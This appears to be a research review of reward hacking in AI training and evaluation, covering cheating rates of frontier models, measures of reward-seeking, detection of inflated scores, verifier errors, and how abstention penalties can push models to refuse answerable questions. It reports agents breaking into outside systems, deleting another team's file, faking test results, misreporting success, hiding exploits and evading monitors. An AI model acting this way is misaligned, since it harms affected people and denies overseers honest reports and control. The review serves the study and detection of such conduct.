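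The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). According to CyberScoop, the institute's definition of cheating includes searching the internet for solutions, attacking unrelated systems and probing the evaluation software for the answer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into another company's systems. METR concluded that they apparently did this mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

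The newest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each model, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating as interfering with whatever awards the score, meeting a target by means that defeat its purpose, or overstepping a limit on what the agent may do. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

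| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

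Small differences in rank mean little here. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and its upper end almost reaches the figure for Gemini 4 Neon. But the difference between the top and bottom of the ranking is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

A low rate of cheating on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere. In Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, 33% of agents built on leading models cheated in the first round of a task, before they could see anyone else's work. But Vaid had told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and an agent could take that as permission to aim for the tests alone.

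More capable models do not consistently cheat more. In Rogero's review, Cursor found that cheating generally rose with capability, except among GPT models. It also rose on the ImpossibleBench test, except among Claude models, but more capable models cheated less on another test, SpecBench. The UK institute saw no relationship and suspected differences in training. Task difficulty may partly explain the disagreement. Models that behave well on standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions, so a stronger model can cheat less on a fixed set of tasks because it can do more of them honestly.

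### Whether the models are after the reward

A cheating rate doesn't show what a model was aiming for. Turner argued that reward can build a habit in a network that doesn't pursue reward, and a habit of skipping difficult tests would look the same from outside as skipping them for reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a way to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what earns reward from the grader, the automated process that scores its work.

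A model that tries to please its users and one that tries to please its grader behave the same when users and grader want the same thing. The researchers therefore made users and grader disagree by changing the model's beliefs. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be easier, but a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and submitted the code that users would prefer.

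Instead, they fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers. In one version, the documents describe a grader that rewards *list comprehensions*, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. A second copy of the same model learns the reverse. Both copies then write code, and the researchers compare them:

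gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader favours them) − (rate when users favour them)

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preference, and a negative gap means that it favors the users' preference. The documents never describe how AI models behave, because the model might copy such descriptions. The opposing preference is also essential because, in early trials with only one preference, models attributed it to everyone else. A model that adopted the grader's style might therefore have been trying to please its users.

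To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. The grader-pleasing version had a gap of 81 percentage points when grader and users disagreed. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original model's lean towards the grader, which is plausible, but the result still leaves some doubt about small gaps.

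Researchers tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more often as training went on. Its choices between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed much less. This is evidence against the simple explanation that later checkpoints respond more strongly to any new document.

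Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completion and leaders who want honesty, and the other described the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, grader rewards honesty |
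|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Percentages understate the change because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move, so Højmark and colleagues measure their coding gaps in log-odds. This is the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. By the same method, the belief about the grader multiplies the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one.

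Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise at a rate close to 87%. Most of the change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty, which cut the rate to 9%. A model that broke promises purely out of habit would not be expected to change so much. The result was similar in a second test, where the model could complete its task only by falsifying reports.

These findings show that one large training run moved a model toward reward-seeking. They are consistent with Turner's position, which was only that training need not produce a reward-seeker. The definition does not specify the model's final goal, because it covers both a model that values a high score for its own sake and one that wants a high score to avoid being modified. The checkpoints are also not the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

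The o3 run can't show whether errors in the reward caused the change, but a comparison with models trained to reward hack gives better evidence. Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of two open-weight models that outside researchers had trained this way. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Training on inflated rewards strengthened reward-seeking in both models.

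### From cheating to other misconduct

In the Denison experiment, training on mild dishonesty occasionally led to reward tampering. A later Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), found effects beyond reward tampering. According to Rogero's summary, learning to reward hack greatly increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

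*Inoculation prompting*, in which the developer tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, worked better. Cheating then counts as following instructions, so training no longer rewards the model for defying them. This explanation fits the results, but researchers don't yet understand the effect well, and Anthropic recommends the method only as one layer of protection. Jan Dubiński and colleagues warned in April 2026 that after common fixes, such misconduct can disappear from ordinary tests but return in settings that contain particular triggers.

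Hu and colleagues took their three tricks from the Anthropic study, and one of their experiments followed its approach more closely. The models learned about the testing software from synthetic documents, and the training prompt didn't mention cheating. All four models still learned to cheat. The written reasoning that accompanied a confirmed hack omitted the trick or presented it as legitimate about 30% of the time for the two Qwen models and nearly 100% of the time for the Llama and Gemma models.

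A model that leaves something out of its reasoning is not necessarily trying to deceive, and these experiments did not test for sabotage. They confirm that the cheating occurs in other models, but not that it leads to the wider misconduct. Faisal reports that a further Anthropic study, in August 2026, again found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

Cheating can also carry over to new tasks without any training. Vaid's 17 experiments used six leading models and 20,111 agents, many of which could see their teammates' submissions. After one problem, the agents moved to a second with an empty record of submissions. Of those that had seen a successful cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop others from copying it. When an AI reviewer had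 rejected one, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated.

Hu and colleagues gave models from several companies programs that a cheating model had written for other problems. After seeing ten programs that mostly relied on the settings-file trick, Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks in 85% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. The early-exit trick spread much less, reaching 19% for Claude Opus 4.7. A settings file looks like a normal part of a software project, so some of the copying of that trick may be ordinary imitation of existing code. This explanation does not apply to the early-exit trick, which is only a command to end the tests.

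### Telling an inflated score from real progress

The most direct sign of inflation is a score gain that disappears when a different grader checks the same work. Hu and colleagues count a submission as a confirmed hack only if it contains a known trick, passes the flawed grader and fails the strict one. They require all three conditions because a program can contain a trick that never runs, and a legitimate program can fail the strict grader for an unrelated reason.

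A second grader can miss the same flaws as the first. On some problems, the two Qwen models passed the strict grader mainly by hard-coding, or writing the expected answers into the program. The strict grader blocked the three tricks but used the same test inputs as the first grader, so hard-coded answers still passed, though they would have failed on new inputs.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared fresh tests with other ways to detect cheating on programming problems. A language model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and adding fresh tests improved detection only slightly. A judge can recognise a hard-coded answer by reading the code, but fresh tests are still useful because they also measure how much of the score remains without it.

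Neither method would catch most of the cases in Cursor's study, because a solution that an agent copied from the internet may be correct and pass any test. The score might not be inflated for someone who only wants working code, but it is inflated as a measure of the agent's ability to solve new problems. Detecting that inflation would require a record of how the agent worked.

Such records can also show a second sign, which is effort spent on the grader instead of the task. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, some of the o3 checkpoints searched for or opened the grading program in up to a third of runs. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. Whether the tests are visible or hidden matters more here than the agent's intent. A programmer may have good reason to read visible tests, but extracting hidden ones contributes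 nothing to the program itself.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) makes this sign easier to measure by planting exploits in ordinary computing tasks. A program can then detect whether an agent has used one, without needing a person or another model to judge. The benchmark also tests whether a warning in the prompt keeps agents from using exploits it doesn't mention.

A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals that it is cheating. In one set of tests that Rogero cites, 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. Developers can have another model scan the reasoning for such passages, but if they also penalise the passages during training, the model being trained may learn to leave them out and continue cheating. An alternative is Wu and Tang's measure of internal activity, which separated cheating from other attempts with a score of 97, where 50 is chance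 and 100 is perfect. Comparison measures such as verbosity scored between 51 and 57.

The third sign is that an agent reports success without achieving the intended result. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. In another 2% or so, agents seriously evaded monitoring, for example by claiming an approval that a reviewing agent had never given. In one session, an agent that was asked to update a set of tests deleted one it could not get to work, noted the deletion in its reasoning, and then told the user that it had converted the tests.

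Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK institute's models often failed to acknowledge that they had cheated, and they described the cheating as wrong in less than half of cases when a user challenged them about it. In the session Zhang describes, comparing the test files before and after the work would have revealed the missing test.

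## Rewards that understate success

When good work scores low, the cause is often the verifier. In training on mathematics problems, the verifier is usually a program that extracts the model's final answer and compares it with an answer key. If the key has 1/2 and the model writes 0.5, a program that only compares text will mark the correct answer wrong. This error is called a *false negative*, while accepting a wrong answer is a *false positive*.

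### How often verifiers reject correct answers

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times. A widely used rule-based verifier rejected about 226,000 of the answers. Two language models then marked the rejected answers again, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake.

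That 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were right, so it doesn't measure how often the verifier rejects right answers. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 problems right, and the verifier rejects 80 of those along with all 200 wrong answers. Then 80 of its 280 rejections, about 29%, are mistakes, but it has rejected only 10% of the right answers.

The second figure matters more for training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that rule-based verifiers wrongly reject, on average, 7% to 14% of correct mathematics answers and 42% to 65% of correct answers to general science questions. Language-model verifiers usually make the opposite mistake and accept wrong answers. The table gives three examples from the review. Its last column, 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, measures how well the verifier separates right answers from wrong ones.

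| Verifier | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | 1 minus both rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, on the MATH-500 test | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model, on the same test | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on other problems | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

Xu and colleagues found that verifiers most often rejected correct answers because of ordinary language in the answer or the key. Formatting differences, such as a missing space, were the next most common cause, followed by differences in notation, such as an interval where the key had an inequality. A verifier's settings also have a large effect. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of common verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of answers, all of them mathematically identical to the key.

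Verifiers can reject correct answers most often on hard problems. One verifier that worked without an answer key rejected 49.0% of the correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest quarter. Programming tests usually err by accepting incorrect programs, but attempts to make them stricter can cause them to reject correct ones. When language models wrote replacement tests for one set of coding tasks, 61.9% of the tests rejected the known correct solution.

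### How rejections slow learning

Let *f* be the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects and *p* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If rewards are 1 and 0, a correct answer earns 1 − f on average and a wrong one earns *p*. The difference between them is

(1 − f) − p = 1 − f − p

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training with a verifier that makes random errors. It finds that the direction of training depends on the sign of the difference between the share of correct answers the verifier accepts and the share of wrong answers it accepts. With a perfect verifier the difference is 1. If it is lower but positive, training still favours correct answers but usually takes longer. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it learns to give wrong answers.

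Random rejection of correct answers slows learning partly because it removes the contrast between answers, and GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of attempts that all receive zero reward. Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time and makes eight attempts. The chance that all eight are wrong is 0.8⁸, or 0.17. If the verifier accepts no wrong answers but rejects half of the correct ones, each attempt has only a 10% chance of earning a reward, and the chance that all eight receive zero rises to 0.9⁸, or 0.43.

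This calculation assumes that the verifier rejects each answer independently. If a problem's answer key contains an unusual phrase, the verifier may reject every correct answer to that problem. The last column below shows the extreme case, in which the verifier rejects all correct answers to half of the problems and none to the rest.

| True success rate | All eight score zero, perfect verifier | Half of correct answers rejected at random | All correct answers to half the problems rejected |
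|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 82% | 83% |
| 20% | 17% | 43% | 58% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 10% | 50% |

Real verifiers seem to fall between the last two columns. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between errors within groups of eight, although some of that may come from difficult problems. In training runs by Xu and colleagues, the verifier marked every answer wrong on 50% of problems at one early stage, while more careful marking did so on only 35%.

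The model still learns from groups with at least one accepted answer, but less accurately. If two of eight answers are right and the verifier accepts only one, the rejected correct answer gets the same negative advantage as the six wrong ones. The model then becomes less likely to repeat a correct answer, as it did in self-grading when a wrong majority outvoted the correct minority.

GRPO makes up for part of the loss by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group with 20% of answers correct, the average difference in advantage between right and wrong answers is 1/0.4, or 2.5. If half of the correct answers are rejected, the difference falls to 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. The learning signal falls by a third, although the difference in average reward has halved.

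Rejecting correct answers (false negatives) appears to do less damage than accepting incorrect ones (false positives). In one study, researchers trained a model on programming problems and added random errors to the rewards, so that the false negative and false positive rates added up to 0.7. The model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives, 14.6 when most were false positives, and 20.8 with no errors. False negatives that only slow learning can still cause a permanent loss if the developer can't afford to train for longer.

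### When the verifier favours a worse method

If a verifier rejects the same share of correct answers from every method, the most accurate method still earns the highest average reward, but unequal rejection rates can change this order. Suppose one method is right 90% of the time, but the verifier accepts only half of its correct answers because of the form they are written in. Another method is right 60% of the time, and the verifier accepts 95% of its correct answers. The first method earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 on average and the second earns 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, so training favours the method that fails more often. In this example, the order reverses once the verifier rejects more than about 37% of the better method's correct answers.

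The model can avoid this loss by learning to keep the good method and change the form of the answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this by training two small models to add and subtract decimals. One verifier rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark for equations. The models learned to leave out the mark and ended up about as accurate as models trained with a perfect verifier.

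A more extreme verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Almost no correct answers earned a reward at first, but the few that did were enough for the models to learn a way around the rule. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model learned to add repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answer. Both models then improved at arithmetic, after a longer delay.

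The models could satisfy these verifiers by leaving out a formatting mark, which doesn't make them worse at arithmetic. The result would probably be worse if the best method required the rejected form. If a verifier rejects every answer in a subject, no answer can earn a reward, and Egashira and colleagues point out that training in that subject can at best stall.

### What better marking gains

Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, to find false negatives. It checks only the answers that the rule-based verifier has rejected, and it adds about 6% to the training time. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B after training with and without TinyV.

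| Test | Rule-based verifier alone | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.7% | 32.4% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% |

Most of the average gain comes from HardVerify-Math, which the researchers built from problems whose answers are hard to verify. They also chose training problems that had produced false negatives, so the benefit would probably be smaller on an ordinary set. Gupta and Joshi add that nobody has reported how many wrong answers TinyV accepts.

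Other corrections have brought similarly modest gains. One verifier that combined rules with a language model improved results by 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time. Another verifier, xVerify, was far more accurate than a rule-based one on a fixed set of answers, but using it as the reward added only 0.8 points.

A developer can also keep the verifier and correct the training updates for its expected errors. One such method needs only an estimate of *f*, which the program gets by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small second verifier. With artificial format errors, this method raised a model's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, such corrections raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule-based reward. These corrections rely on all correct answers being equally likely to be rejected, which is often untrue.

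### When "I don't know" scores zero

A grader can also undervalue an honest "I don't know." Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing someone's birthday correctly. If a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, the model scores higher on average by guessing (0.2 points) than by admitting ignorance.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining is never the best response when wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, because at least one possible answer always has some chance of being right. They argue that this helps explain why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

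Whether a zero for abstaining is deflated depends on the designer's standard. Zero may be fair in a quiz where guesses do no harm. If a false answer could mislead someone, "I don't know" deserves a higher reward than a false answer. If a wrong answer deserves 0 and a correct one deserves 1, an abstention might deserve 0.5, and a zero would be half a point too low.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct points for errors and state the deduction in the question. If the designer wants an answer only when the model is more than *t* confident, each error should cost t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability *q* of being right then earns on average

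q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when *q* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 75%, an error costs 3 points. The birthday guess would then earn 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points, so the model should abstain.

A later paper by the same group, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tested the idea on four leading models with 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This reduced errors but lowered ordinary accuracy for all four models, with Gemini 3 Pro falling from 0.71 to 0.61. When the prompt included the scoring rules for abstentions and errors, and each error effectively lost a point, the same technique raised all four scores, and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 0.46 to 0.55.

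The experiment shows that the scoring rule can decide whether a more honest model looks better or worse. It doesn't show how the rule affects training, because the researchers only evaluated finished models. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the related point that changing a benchmark affects the training reward only if developers also train on that benchmark. Scores can still have an indirect effect, since developers use them to choose which models and methods to keep.

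*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues attribute false answers to both inability and incentive but don't separate the two by experiment. Its design compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest response differs.

### When penalties make a model stop answering

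Using the error penalty as a training reward can cause the opposite problem. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model may learn to refuse questions it could answer.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3, a refusal scores 0, and the model is right half of the time overall. Answering everything earns an average of 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 point per question, so early training reduces the model's general tendency to answer. This also affects questions that the model would get right 90% of the time, where answering earns an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points. The best policy would answer those questions and refuse the others, but the model uses many of the same weights to decide on both, so it can learn to refuse both.

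The usual KL penalty does little to stop this. As the probability of answering approaches zero, the effect of the reward and the penalty's pull towards the original model shrink by the same factor, so the model stays near total refusal for a long time. Meanwhile, its average reward rises from −1 towards 0, which looks like progress. In an experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model took no more than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve. A single run with a larger model eventually recovered.

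In GRPO, if seven of eight attempts are refusals and the eighth is a wrong answer, the wrong answer's advantage is −√7, whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. A correct answer in its place would have an advantage of +√7. Once answers become this rare, the model effectively learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, whatever threshold the designer chose.

Che and colleagues recommend requiring the model to answer every question during training and to state its confidence, *c*, as a number between 0 and 1. The model receives one reward for a correct answer and another for accurate confidence, calculated as 1 − (outcome − c)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The confidence reward is highest on average when *c* equals the true chance of being right. The system abstains only in use, by withholding answers whose confidence is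 below a chosen threshold. In their experiments, the model answered more questions and was more accurate and better calibrated.

Their proof of collapse depends on several conditions, including that answering everything loses points on average, and other results are less discouraging. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining could substantially reduce wrong answers without severe harm to performance, particularly in larger models. But *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training. When every attempt in a group is either wrong or an abstention, any credit for abstaining makes abstention the highest-scoring response, and the model may stop attempting answers before it has learned enough to succeed.

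### Lowering rewards on purpose

Designers sometimes accept deflation because they fear inflation more. For example, they may have several reward models score each answer and use the lowest score. Suppose three models score three answers as follows.

| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Nonsense that fools two models | 1.0, 1.0, 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.2 | 0 |
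| Good but unusual | 0.95, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Ranking the answers by their lowest score puts the ordinary answer above the nonsense, which would win if they were ranked by their average score. But it also puts the ordinary answer above the unusual one, which is the best of the three.

Taking the lowest score from several reward models understates quality most where the models disagree. If five reward models make independent, normally distributed errors, the lowest score is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the true value. If the standard deviation is 0.1 on familiar answers and 0.3 on unfamiliar ones, the lowest score understates the quality of familiar answers by about 0.12 and unfamiliar ones by about 0.35. An unfamiliar answer must therefore be about 0.23 better to get the same score, which discourages the model being trained from exploring. Standard versions of TD3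 and SAC, the two robot-training algorithms in Lee and colleagues' experiments, similarly use the lower of two estimates of future return.

When verifiers can only accept or reject, using the lowest score means that an answer passes only if every verifier accepts it. Suppose each of three verifiers wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, all three accept 0.9³ (73%) of the correct answers and 0.3³ (about 3%) of the wrong ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates grows from 60 percentage points with one verifier to 70 with three. With stricter verifiers, which reject 30% of correct answers and accept 5% of wrong ones, the gap shrinks from 65 points to 34. Requiring agreement helps if the verifiers are lenient and can hurt if they are already strict.

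The benefit of combining verifiers depends on their making different mistakes, and Zhou's panel of judges often made the same ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

Designers can also deflate rewards deliberately to protect other agents. In *Designing Non-greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents with Diminishing Reward Shaping*, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained agents to compete for apples on a small grid, where a stronger agent could move twice as far per turn. They multiplied each agent's reward by a factor that depended on how much it had collected in the last few turns. In one version, an agent received full reward up to a threshold and nothing for further apples until its recent total fell. This gave the stronger agent less reason to take all the apples, and it needed to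 know only its own recent rewards.

The weaker agent collected noticeably more under this scheme, but the total harvest tended to fall when the stronger agent held back, because a new apple appeared only after an agent had taken an earlier one. When apples were scarce, the scheme changed little, probably because the stronger agent seldom collected enough to reach the threshold. Sun and colleagues intended this, since they wanted strong agents to share only when they had plenty, but it also means the scheme protects weaker agents least when they are most likely to go without.

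These lower rewards understate how many apples an agent has gathered, but they may be accurate if the designer's standard includes leaving some for others.

A model might also hold back its performance during training, which would lower its reward even if the scoring were accurate.

### Telling deflation from lack of ability

A low reward alone doesn't show that an agent failed. Eight correct answers that the verifier rejects produce the same eight zeros as eight wrong answers. A shrinking reward scale can also make an improving agent's record look flat. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes the same point about factual questions, where an answer that doesn't match the key may be a valid one that the key leaves out.

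Some behaviours can suggest that a model learned from deflated rewards. It may give up, as the agent did when a heavy step penalty made ending the maze quickly the best option. It may avoid hard tasks if the verifier rejects more correct answers to them. It may also insist on one format or language because the others earned no reward. A weak model can do all of these things too, so each sign needs to be tested.

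| Behaviour | Test | Result that points to deflation |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up or says "I don't know" | Say that errors cost nothing and require an answer | Many of the answers are correct |
| Avoids hard tasks | Assign hard tasks and have an independent marker check the work | The work is better than its recorded reward |
| Always uses one format | Ask for the same answers in other formats | The answers stay correct but the reward falls |

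Kalai and colleagues' 2026 paper includes an example of the first test. Under ordinary scoring, GPT-5-mini was slightly less accurate than the older o4-mini, partly because it often abstained while o4-mini guessed at almost everything. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two.

Re-marking answers requires care, because a lenient second marker can make a weak model's original marks look too low. The language-model verifier in the first table accepted a third of wrong answers. Xu and colleagues reduced this risk by requiring two models to agree and checking a sample by hand.

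*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tests the verifier directly, without a second marker. It rewrites the correct answer from the key in an equivalent form, such as 0.5 for 1/2, and submits it. Because the rewritten answer is known to be correct, any rejection is a false negative. The method counts crashes separately, so a verifier isn't credited with rejecting an answer it failed to read. This test can prove that a verifier is faulty, but a developer still has to check whether the model's own answers take the forms the verifier rejects.

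If a model fails in every format and under every reliable grader, it lacks the ability now, but reward deflation may have caused this. Repeatedly grading a correct method as wrong during training makes the model less likely to use it. Running the same tests on a version saved before that training shows whether the model could once do the task.
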